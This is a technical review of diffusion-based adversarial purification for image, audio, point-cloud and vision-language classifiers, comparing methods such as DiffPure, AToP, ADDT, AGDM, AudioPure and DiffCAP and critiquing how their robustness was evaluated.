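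The effect varies even more between individual corruptions. Purification with initial noise raised accuracy from 32.94% to 84.87% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 87.94% to 62.99% on fog and from 75.21% to 48.04% on reduced contrast. This purifier loses about ten points of accuracy on clean images, which accounts for less than half of either drop.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to corruptions having no norm limit, which means the added noise can't screen them out as it does small perturbations. That explains why noise fails to help with fog, but not why it makes the result so much worse. A likely reason is that fog and low contrast weaken the image itself, so the same noise hides more detail and the denoiser has to generate much of the content. If a corruption reduces contrast to 30%, noise of 0.25 hides as much detail as noise of 0.83 would in the original image. For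 DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model, that corresponds to a $t^*$ of about 0.36, which is much too high for this dataset.

An adversarially trained network in the same comparison also has this weakness, with 60.30% accuracy on fog and 43.11% on contrast. A classifier trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, did much better, with 90.14% on contrast and 88.78% on average. Yoon and colleagues also used AugMix to train the score network, which raised the average accuracy of ADP without initial noise to 82.63%. With this approach, the designer has to decide in advance which kinds of change to train the purifier on.

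### Colour, low frequencies and patches

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions. They give no measurements, but a simple calculation suggests why a tint would survive. Suppose someone raises every red value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05. At $t^* = 0.1$, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 on the same scale, but the average of that noise over all 1,024 red values has a standard deviation of only about 0.005, so the tint remains obvious. If the average red value of clean images varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the one-step denoising formula keeps 99.7% of the tint, because the tint looks like normal variation between photographs.

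Other smooth changes, such as soft patches of light and dark, should survive purification for the same reason. According to Wesego and Rooshenas, *DiffBreak* showed that low-frequency changes can make standard diffusion purification collapse when the attacker also accounts for visual similarity.

A 2025 test of attacks on an image's frequencies seems to contradict this. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy split an image into amplitudes $M$ and phases $\phi$ and constructed the attacked image as

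$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(M\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\;e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\Big)+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The attack multiplies the amplitudes by $\delta_{\text{mag}}$, shifts the phases by $\delta_{\text{phase}}$ and adds $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$ to the pixels. It has no fixed budget. A penalty on the ℓ2 distance from the original keeps the change small while the attack raises the classifier's loss.

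The five attacks target pixels, amplitudes and phases separately and in two combinations. The attacked ImageNet images were then purified with $t^* = 0.15$, and the table averages the results over the attacks. ViT-B-16 and Swin-B are vision transformers.

| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.69% | 7.52% | 70.08% | 65.58% |
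| ViT-B-16 | 80.47% | 0.90% | 75.96% | 74.74% |
| Swin-B | 84.57% | 0.01% | 78.83% | 77.34% |

After purification, the models were nearly as accurate on attacked images as on clean images that had also been purified. Purification even worked slightly better for the transformers, where the attacks changed mainly middle and low frequencies, than for ResNet-50, where they changed mainly high frequencies.

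However, Amerehi and Healy seem to have optimised the attacks against the classifier alone. Such a perturbation stops working once it loses its exact shape, so a purifier can succeed without removing all of it. An attacker who knew about the purifier could look for low-frequency changes that survive it.

The same problem affects their comparison with adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 39.53% under these attacks, compared with 66.21% for purification. But the attack probably targeted the adversarially trained network directly, while the attack used against purification did not take the purifier into account.

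In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small region as much as they like, for example with a printed sticker. None of the three attacks in DiffPure's test for unseen threats works this way. DiffPure's noise is far too weak to hide a patch with strong colours, and the denoiser may well keep a sticker because real photographs contain stickers. Noise strong enough to hide the patch would also destroy the rest of the picture, since DiffPure adds the same amount everywhere. A purifier that first located the patch could replace only that region.

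### Generated images without a clean original

An attacker can also make an unrestricted adversarial image, which does not start from an original photograph. They use a generative model to produce a picture of, say, a cat, and steer the generation so that the classifier gives it another label. No perturbation budget applies, because there is no clean original to compare the image with.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, tested purifiers on images from AdvDiff, an attack of this kind. Accuracy with DiffPure was 21.56% on CIFAR-10 and 24.82% on ImageNet, compared with 95.42% and 91.48% on images from the same generators without the attack. Lee and Kim's gradual schedule and two guided purifiers did little better, reaching at most 26.74% on either dataset.

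Dai and colleagues point out that these attackers generate images with the same diffusion models that purifiers use. The images are therefore already natural by the standard of the purifier's model, and it is unclear why purification would change them. On ImageNet, the attack used a latent diffusion model, while DiffPure normally uses a different one. If Dai and colleagues kept DiffPure's usual model, the low accuracy on ImageNet suggests that a natural-looking image can survive purification even when the two models differ.

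One objection is that the correct label for a generated image is uncertain. The test counts the class requested from the generator as correct, but the steering could have changed the image enough to make another label reasonable. People would have to label the images to rule this out.

A second attack in their tests, DiffAttack, starts from real ImageNet photographs. DiffPure kept 59.15% accuracy under it, compared with 68.22% on clean images. Dai and colleagues explain that these images are more like ordinary perturbed photographs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that a different method, also called DiffAttack, is the one that breaks diffusion purifiers. The survey also lists an attack that follows each PGD step with a diffusion step, which pulls the altered image back towards natural images, so any perturbation left at the end has already been through something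 close to purification.

Dai and colleagues' own purifier first blurs the image by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours. A diffusion model trained for super-resolution then restores the detail in 15 steps. They call the method gradient-free because, unlike guided purifiers, it doesn't compute a gradient at each denoising step. Against AdvDiff, its accuracy was 33.97% on CIFAR-10 and 42.21% on ImageNet. This is better than DiffPure, perhaps because blurring discards some of the misleading detail and the diffusion model fills it in differently. The system still misclassified most of the attacked images, and Dai and colleagues recommend using the purified images mainly to detect attacks.

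Their results for ordinary perturbations look much stronger but are less reliable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 80.86% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but the blurring code blocks gradients, so their attack computed gradients only through the diffusion model. An attacker could easily include the blur, because averaging neighbouring pixels has a known gradient. In their ImageNet tests, blurring alone kept 55.85% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is implausible if the attack had accounted for the blur. They also report 81.24% under BPDA, but Wang and colleagues found that BPDA's identity approximation suits simple filters much better than diffusion models, which change even clean images a lot.

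### Which changes Gaussian noise covers

The size of a change alone does not predict whether purification removes it. The next table compares the calculated lengths of changes to CIFAR-10 images with the length of DiffPure's noise at $t^* = 0.1$. The last column follows from the denoising formula and the tests above.

| Change | ℓ2 length | Length in noise standard deviations | Likely effect of purification |
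|---|---|---|---|
| Fine pixel pattern, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | Noise partly hides it, and the denoiser removes most patterns that are rare in clean images |
| Fine pixel pattern, 8/255 everywhere | 1.74 | 10 | The denoiser removes most such patterns, but an adaptive attacker can find ones it keeps |
| Red tint of 0.05 | 1.6 | 9 | The denoiser keeps it as normal colour variation |
| Five-by-five patch, every value changed by 0.5 | 4.3 | 25 | Noise can't hide it, and the denoiser may keep it as an object |

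The tint and the 8/255 pattern are almost the same length, so the noise hides them about equally well, but the denoiser then treats them differently. Purification protects against a new attack if the attack adds small, fine-grained changes that clean images rarely contain, whatever norm the attacker uses. It protects much less against warps, tints and generated images, which can all look natural. The noise does harm on foggy or low-contrast images because it hides detail that the corruption has already weakened.

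Some designers have responded by training the purifier on attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas's TARO combines denoised images from several noise levels, using high noise for the overall structure and low noise for the details. Without training on attacks, it worked well against ℓ∞ perturbations but less well against ℓ2 ones, which they describe as smoother and more spread out. Adding a model of perturbations, trained on attacked images, made TARO more robust, but Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that such a defence depends on which attacks those images contain.

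## What is gained by combining purification with adversarial training?

Adding adversarial training makes purifiers more robust, by about 4 to 17 percentage points in published tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with EOT. It is less clear whether the combination beats adversarial training alone, because the strongest one described here only roughly matches adversarially trained networks from 2021. A designer can put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, train the purifier on attacks, or steer the denoising with a separate robust classifier.

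### A purifier in front of a robust classifier

This pairing needs no new training loop. The classifier trains on attacked images and the diffusion model on clean ones, so the classifier first receives purified images when the system is in use.

Nie and colleagues combined DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 that had been adversarially trained with additional data, and tested the combination on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network alone was somewhat less robust than DiffPure with an ordinary classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, and slightly more robust against ℓ2 attacks. Nie and colleagues report that combining the two improved robust accuracy in both tests, with a larger gain over DiffPure alone under ℓ2.

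In contrast, Lee and Kim found that their adversarially trained classifier was less robust with purification than without it. The choice of attack could explain the disagreement, because adding a diffusion purifier can raise accuracy under AutoAttack just by disrupting the attack's gradients.

Adding a purifier could also harm an adversarially trained classifier's performance. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, purified images ended up about twice as far from their clean originals as an 8/255 perturbation can move them, so the classifier receives images from well outside the region it trained on. Most of that distance is probably harmless new texture, but the classifier's training doesn't guarantee that.

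Other tests of combining the two methods found gains. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues' Langevin purifier added one point on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) put an adversarially trained ResNet-18 behind their own purifier, which raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. They also describe earlier systems that trained the classifier adversarially behind a purifier, or trained both parts together, which took a long time.

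### Training the purifier on the classifier's mistakes

AToP leaves the classifier alone and trains the purifier. The system first damages the image at random, for example by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and blanking out a quarter of it in small patches. The purifier, a generative adversarial network or an autoencoder, then fills in the missing content. Starting from a purifier that already does this on clean images, each round of training takes three steps:

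1. It alters the training images to raise the classifier's loss, using a one-step gradient attack.
2. It damages the altered images, purifies them and classifies the results.
3. It updates the purifier's weights and keeps the classifier's weights fixed.

The loss for the update is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(x';\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(f_\theta(\tau(x'))),\,y\big)$$

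where $x'$ is the attacked image, $\tau$ is the random damage, $f_\theta$ is the purifier and $g$ is the classifier. The first term is the purifier's original training loss, and the second is the classification error, with $\lambda = 0.1$. In the published formula for the adversarial network, the first term rewards the purifier for reproducing the attacked image, perturbation included. Only the classification term teaches it to make the perturbation harmless.

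The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10, before and after this training.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 44.73% → 59.18% | 45.12% → 65.43% | 38.48% → 40.23% |
| Adversarial network | 59.57% → 72.85% | 63.69% → 80.47% | 38.89% → 43.55% |

As with LightPure, AutoAttack is a fairer test here than for DiffPure. Even so, the gain was smaller under PGD with EOT. With a ResNet-18 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, training raised the robust accuracy of the version with noise and patches from 63.09% to 68.75%.

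Clean accuracy also rose in the same comparison, from 84.18% to 90.04%. Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy, but this purifier had room to improve it because the random damage had removed details that the classifier uses. Training on the classifier's loss trains the purifier to restore those details. Training on clean images alone gave the highest clean accuracy, and training on attacked images gave the highest robust accuracy.

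Lin and colleagues first tried to train a diffusion model this way and found it too slow. Generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the adversarial network. At those rates, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take five days instead of 52 minutes.

### Perturbations shaped like noise

Liu and colleagues reduce this computation by using one denoising step during training instead of a whole reverse process. Their method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), is based on their view that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness and remove perturbations poorly. It starts from an existing diffusion model and repeats two stages.

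The first stage searches for a harmful perturbation while keeping the diffusion model and classifier fixed. Each of its five iterations adds noise and the current perturbation to a clean image, denoises the result in one step, classifies it, and changes the perturbation to raise the classifier's loss. The second stage adds noise and the final perturbation to the image and updates the diffusion model to recover the clean original.

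Unlike AToP, ADDT trains the purifier on the distance to the clean image. The classifier only helps to find the perturbations.

Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, and an ordinary perturbation doesn't look like it. ADDT therefore draws as many Gaussian values as the perturbation has and puts them in the same order of size. If a perturbation has the values −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the draws are 0.4, −1.2 and 1.5, the mapped version is −1.2, 1.5 and 0.4. This keeps the pattern of high and low values but changes their sizes. The training image is

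$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\varepsilon + \lambda_t\,\varepsilon_\delta\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise and $\varepsilon_\delta$ is the mapped perturbation. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_t = 0.03\sqrt{\alpha(t)/(1-\alpha(t))}$, with an upper limit of 0.3. Below that limit, the formula amounts to adding $0.03\,\varepsilon_\delta$ to the clean image before the forward process. On the usual colour scale from −1 to 1, this is about half the length of a full 8/255 perturbation, so ADDT trains on weaker changes than the ones in the test. Raising 0.03 to 0.04 made little difference with 100 denoising steps.

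Training takes 50 passes through the data and 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after ADDT. Both attacks use PGD with EOT and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first uses 20 steps with 10 random runs per step, and the second uses 200 steps with 20 runs per step.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Shorter attack | Longer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
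| DDPM, 100 steps | 85.94% → 85.64% | 47.27% → 51.46% | 41.02% → 46.19% |
| DDIM, 10 steps | 88.96% → 88.18% | 43.16% → 47.85% | 36.23% → 41.11% |
| DiffPure | 89.26% → 89.94% | 55.96% → 62.11% | 48.93% → 55.76% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains, because robust accuracy stayed at 47.27% when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the DDPM version on clean images instead. ADDT also raised robust accuracy when the attacker knew all the random draws, which suggests that the purifier became better at removing perturbations. The DDPM version gained more with only five denoising steps, from 21.78% to 30.27%.

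ADDT's gains were smaller in other tests. Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack's version for random defences accepts an altered image once it fools the system a single time, even if the image usually fails to do so. They changed the attack to score each candidate over 20 runs, which lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%. Against this corrected attack, ADDT raised accuracy only to 58.20%. Under ℓ2 attacks, it improved DiffPure by less than a point. On ImageNet at 4/255, the longer attack left 35.83% accuracy with ADDT and 35.31% without, a difference too small to be meaningful on about 1,000 images. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data might be necessary.

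The absolute figures are probably too high, because DiffPure's accuracy under the shorter attack dropped by about 25 points when *DiffBreak* corrected the gradients. ADDT may still help under corrected gradients, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### A robust classifier as the guide

Guidance from an ordinary classifier can push an attacked image towards the wrong class. In *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) therefore train a separate classifier to do the guiding, leaving the diffusion model and the protected classifier unchanged. The method is called AGDM, after the paper's other title, *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

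The guide $h$ learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(h(x),y\big) + \lambda\max_{x'} d\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over the images within the budget around $x$, and $d$ measures how much two sets of class scores differ. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the scores under attack. Lin and colleagues use $\lambda = 6$. A larger $\lambda$ raises the system's robust accuracy and lowers its clean accuracy. Because this is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, the training loop never runs the diffusion model.

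During purification, each denoising step shifts the image by the step's variance times

$$\nabla\log p_h(y\mid x_t) - \nabla d\big(h(x_a),h(x_t)\big)$$

The first part raises the guide's confidence in a label. The second moves the image towards images with class scores similar to those of the attacked input $x_a$. Earlier input guidance compared pixels, which reintroduced the perturbation. A robust guide gives similar scores to the clean and attacked images, so matching those scores should preserve the content without restoring the perturbation.

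On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, AGDM had 90.42% clean accuracy and 64.06% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 17 points higher than DiffPure's in the same test and 8 points higher than that of Lee and Kim's gradual schedule. Under AutoAttack, AGDM's accuracy was 78.12%, so AutoAttack again overestimated a diffusion purifier's robustness, this time by 14 points. On ImageNet at 4/255, AGDM's robust accuracy of 45.90% was 7 points higher than DiffPure's, but its clean accuracy of 68.75% was almost 3 points lower.

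Some of this robustness must come from the guide, which is itself an adversarially trained classifier, so AGDM should be compared with such networks as well as with other purifiers. AGDM is about level with the most robust adversarially trained networks in Lee and Kim's tests, if each network is scored under the attack that lowers its accuracy more. With a WideResNet-28-10, AGDM's robust accuracy is less than a percentage point higher than the adversarially trained network's, and its clean accuracy is three points higher. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, AGDM's robust accuracy of 66.41% is almost the same as the adversarially trained network's, but that network has higher clean accuracy and needs no denoising. Lin and colleagues took about 14 hours on four graphics cards to run one attack on 512 images.

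AGDM's figure could also fall further if its test left the guidance out of the gradient, as earlier tests of guided purifiers did.

### Do trained purifiers still stop unseen attacks?

A purifier trained on one kind of attack could lose its protection against others, as happens with classifiers. AToP and AGDM were tested with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, against the three attacks that Nie and colleagues used to test DiffPure. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns give results for AutoAttack, and StAdv is the attack that moves pixels.

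| System | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |
| AGDM | 89.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 59.4% |

AGDM and AToP both protected against StAdv at least as well as DiffPure did. This is a fair before-and-after comparison for AGDM, which adds a guide to much the same purifier. AToP uses a different generative model from DiffPure, so it would be better compared with its own purifier before training. Lin, Li and colleagues attribute this breadth of protection to the random damage, since it destroys perturbations of any kind before the purifier can learn their particular patterns.

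ADDT provides more direct evidence that the choice of training perturbation matters. Liu and colleagues trained a version on ℓ∞ perturbations without reshaping them into Gaussian noise. With the DDIM sampler, this raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 42.19% to 50.49%, while standard ADDT reached 46.48%. But ℓ2 accuracy stayed about the same as before training, at 70.31%, slightly below the 71.19% of standard ADDT. Training this way also made the diffusion model much worse at generating realistic images.

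### Do they still work with any classifier?

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) warns that including the classifier in a diffusion model's training would tie the defence to that classifier. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model using ADDT with a WideResNet-28-10, then using it to protect other networks. With the DDPM sampler, robust accuracy was 51.46% for the training classifier, 52.54% for a larger WideResNet, 48.63% for a vision transformer and 46.09% for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They report that ADDT improved protection for the other classifiers too, so one round of training can serve several classifiers.

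AToP is more likely to become tied to its classifier, because the classifier's loss directly shapes the purifier's output. Its main experiments use several classifiers but don't show whether a purifier trained with one protects another. AGDM can guide purification for different classifiers without changing the classifiers. But its guide is specific to a set of classes, so a new task needs a new guide, whereas DiffPure needs only a diffusion model trained on suitable images.

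A purifier trained without a classifier may not be compatible with every classifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that diffusion purifiers lower a classifier's accuracy on images that differ slightly from the training data, for example in colour. The paper attributes this to differences between the purifier's and the classifier's training objectives and data augmentation. A non-diffusion purifier trained with a purification loss preserved more of the classifier's accuracy.

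### Using the diffusion model only during training

Diffusion models can also generate extra images for adversarial training. Lin, Tao and colleagues list a network trained this way at 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal. The paper finds that these representations are diverse and partly robust, and that learning from them improves adversarial training. The trained classifier runs without a purifier, so this use of a diffusion model adds no computing time when the classifier labels an image.

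## How does the method carry over to audio, speech, point clouds and vision-language models?

Purification can protect any system whose inputs a diffusion model can restore after Gaussian noise is added. Researchers have tried it on spoken command recognition, speaker identification, point clouds and vision-language models. The procedure hardly changes, but what counts as a small perturbation and what kind of detail can be lost depend on the field. Some of the results look far better than DiffPure's on images, often because the attacks used to test them did not take the purifier into account.

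### Spoken commands

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AudioPure, a purifier for systems that recognise single spoken words. Its main tests use recordings of the digits zero to nine. Both datasets in the paper consist of spoken words, although a later paper describes AudioPure as a defence for emotion classification.

AudioPure purifies a recording's waveform, the list of numbers that tracks air pressure over time. The classifier then converts the purified waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. AudioPure uses DiffWave, an existing diffusion model for sound. It runs only the first three of DiffWave's 200 forward steps, which add noise, and then denoises the result. DiffWave accepts recordings of any length, whereas DiffPure's image models need inputs of a fixed size.

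The ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 lets the attacker change each sample in the waveform by up to 0.1% of the range from −1 to 1. The ℓ2 budget of 0.253 is the ℓ2 norm of a change of 0.002 to every sample in a one-second recording with 16,000 samples. For such a recording, the ℓ2 attacker can make any change the ℓ∞ attacker can, and can also concentrate the change in a few samples. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 budget is much smaller than the ℓ2 norm of the largest change the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

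If DiffWave follows the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues give for another of their models, three forward steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024. That is 12 times the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 norm of the full perturbation is still about 10 times the noise standard deviation, the same as for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so the noise doesn't erase the perturbation.

The table gives accuracy on spoken digits. Both PGD attacks take 100 steps and include the purifier. The FAKEBOB attack only queries the system.

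| Defence | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion model on the spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% | not reported |

AudioPure beats adversarial training by 13 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 19 under ℓ2 attacks, but trails it by 6 points under FAKEBOB. The last row shows the result of treating the spectrogram as an image and purifying it with an image-type diffusion model, which does much worse under ℓ2 attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram lacks information that the waveform still contains.

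They also varied the number of forward steps under a 10-step attack. At the usual perturbation budget, one forward step gave 94% accuracy and ten gave 67%. At eight times that budget, one step gave 0% and five gave 69%. As with images, larger perturbations need more noise, but too much noise destroys the word. On a second dataset with four keywords, AudioPure had 91% clean accuracy and only 61% under the 10-step attack.

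These are adaptive tests, and averaging gradients over more random runs hardly changed the results. But Wu and colleagues computed the gradients with the adjoint method, which had led to large overestimates of DiffPure's robustness. The method's errors probably grow with longer denoising steps, and AudioPure removes all its noise in only three steps, so its robustness may be overestimated too. Ordinary backpropagation through three network calls would fit in memory and show whether it is.

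A certified version of the method gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. With heavier noise and one-step denoising, it guaranteed the right label for 40% of recordings at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, almost exactly the budget in the attack test. A classifier trained on noisy recordings, with no diffusion model, reached 39%. The diffusion model helped more at a radius of 1, where the figures were 21% with it and 14% without it. However, the heavier noise reduced the certified version's accuracy on unattacked recordings to only 45%.

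### Speaker verification

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person by computing a similarity score and accepting the pair if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes occur at the same rate. A lower EER is better, 50% is chance, and anything above 50% means the attacker has made impostors score higher than genuine users.

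Bai, Zhang and Li (2023) introduced DAP, the first diffusion purifier for speaker verification, in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*. DAP also uses the DiffWave architecture, but they trained it on recordings attacked with PGD, so it loses the usual advantage of training without attacks. The perturbations are very faint, since the signal is about 10,000 times as powerful.

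Accounts differ on whether DAP adds noise before denoising. The original paper describes a forward process that adds noise, followed by denoising, as in DiffPure. The 2026 paper by Bai and colleagues on a noise predictor for speaker verification says that DAP denoises the attacked recording directly. The two papers share three authors, including the first author, so the later description may match the code more closely.

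On 1,000 pairs of recordings, the attack raised the EER from 0.83% to 91.68%. DAP lowered it to 3.34% after brief training and to 7.09% after much longer training. On genuine recordings, the longer training reduced the EER from 2.51% to 1.25%. However, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, without a diffusion model, gave 3.73% on attacked recordings and 2.28% on genuine ones.

DAP's clearer advantage is in sound quality. Its output scored 3.12 on a standard speech-quality scale, compared with 1.56 for the recordings with added noise. Five people listened to 50 purified recordings, and in 52% of cases they heard no difference from the original.

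Bai, Zhang and Li state that their attackers did not know about the defence. The results therefore show that DAP repairs recordings made to fool an unprotected system, but provide very little evidence about how it performs against an attacker who has studied it. Even without such an attacker, DAP did worse when a later team that included its first author retrained it and tested it on 4,000 pairs, with an EER of 21.85% under a 50-step PGD attack.

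### Does speech purification need a denoiser?

Since plain noise did so well, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the added noise or the denoiser accounts for more of AudioPure's effect. They ran it on speaker verification using one forward step, with and without the denoiser. On attacked recordings, the equal error rate (EER) was 3.85% with the denoiser and 4.05% without it. Removing the denoiser also made purification about 11 times faster.

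They concluded that the forward noise provides most of the robustness, and replaced it with noise that a network adapts to each recording. The network trains on attacked recordings, using feedback from a fixed verification system on whether the result still sounds like the right speaker. Their main version, PnP-Diff, follows the noise schedule of a diffusion model. A simpler version, PnP-Gaussian, adds the learned noise directly to the waveform. Both take 14 milliseconds to process one second of sound on a data-centre GPU.

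The next table gives EERs under a 50-step gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The attack targets only the verification system in the third column and also computes gradients through the purifier in the fourth.

| Purifier | Genuine recordings | Attack ignores purifier | Attack includes purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
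| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | not reported |
| Gaussian noise of 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise and AudioPure perform about equally well in the third column, which supports the claim that noise is enough. But in the fourth column, where the attack includes the purifier, plain noise fails badly while AudioPure holds up fairly well. The finding that the denoiser adds almost nothing therefore depends on using an attack that ignores it.

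AudioPure's denoiser apparently left almost all of the noise in place, perhaps because it had learned from short spoken digits and not from interviews. Recordings that had gone through AudioPure scored 1.44 for speech quality, the same as recordings with plain noise of 0.01, and measured distortion was nearly identical too. The denoiser is therefore unlikely to have removed the perturbation. It more likely gave the attacker worse gradients, which would make 10.40% too favourable.

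The 41.60% EER is also odd, because the recordings that defeated the noise defence raised the unprotected system's EER only to 2.40%. A perturbation that works through random noise would normally work without it. The attack may have been fitted to particular noise draws that the test then reused, in which case fresh noise would give a lower EER than 41.60%.

PnP-Diff gives better evidence that a purifier can work without a denoiser, because it matches AudioPure under both attacks and does less damage to genuine recordings. But the choice of formula matters greatly, since PnP-Gaussian also uses learned noise and did worse than chance. Adding a denoiser trained on PnP-Diff's own noise raised speech quality from 1.61 to 3.59, but also raised the EER from 11.15% to 20.60% under the attack that included the purifier. For speech, denoising therefore seems mainly to make the result pleasant to listen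 to.

### Point clouds and text

A point cloud, such as a laser scanner produces, describes an object's surface as a list of 3D positions. An attacker can move, add or remove points, and these changes pose different problems for a purifier.

Shifting every point in a point cloud by a small distance is the attack most like changing the pixels of an image. A norm can limit the shift, and Gaussian noise on the coordinates can hide it. Added points need a limit on their number instead, and each may lie far from the surface. Noise won't hide such a point, but a denoiser that pulls every point towards a plausible surface could make it harmless. Removal is probably the hardest case, because the remaining points are all where they should be. If an attacker deletes the handle of a mug, the denoiser would have to generate a new one, even though a cup without a handle is also a plausible object.

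*PointDP* (2022) brought diffusion purification to point clouds, using diffusion models for three-dimensional shapes. The paper reports that two earlier purifiers, IF-Defense and LPC, are vulnerable to PGD-style attacks. Early image purifiers had failed in much the same way under gradient-based attacks. The paper also reports that standard adversarial training weakens under strong black-box attacks.

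Text is less like images, because an attacker swaps whole words or characters instead of making small numerical changes that noise could cover. Even so, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists three diffusion purifiers for text classifiers and one for language models that also take images.

### Adding noise until a vision-language model's view settles

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and a language model writes the answer from the embedding and the instruction. The attacker changes the pixels within an ℓ∞ budget, as before, but now aims to cause a wrong caption or answer.

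Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed a purifier called DiffCAP for these models. DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image, while DiffCAP adds noise in small steps and stops when the embedding stops changing much:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x_{t+0.01}),\,\phi(x_t)\big) \ge 0.96$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. A pretrained image diffusion model then removes the noise. The first step adds noise of about 0.022 in pixel values, nearly three times the size of a 2/255 perturbation.

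To find the threshold of 0.96, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 clean images and their attacked copies until the similarities for the two groups looked like samples from one distribution. They then used the average similarity of the clean group as the threshold. DiffCAP therefore needs some attacked images for calibration, though none for training.

The rule usually stops well before $t^* = 0.075$, the timestep used for DiffPure. Purification takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

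An attacker might exploit DiffCAP's stopping rule by looking for a perturbation that fools the model and also keeps the embedding steady under a little noise. In the published pseudocode, DiffCAP keeps the image from just before the step that passes the test. If the code does the same, an image that passes at the first step goes to the model unpurified.

### What the recovery theorem covers

Fu and colleagues prove that an attacked image regains its correct label once the forward process has added enough noise. The proof turns the guarantee from randomised smoothing around. Instead of asking how large a perturbation a given amount of noise can withstand, it asks how much noise a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ requires:

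$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}} \;>\; \frac{2\|\delta\|}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

When noise is added to the clean image, the classifier must output the correct label with probability at least $p_1$ and any other label with probability at most $p_2$.

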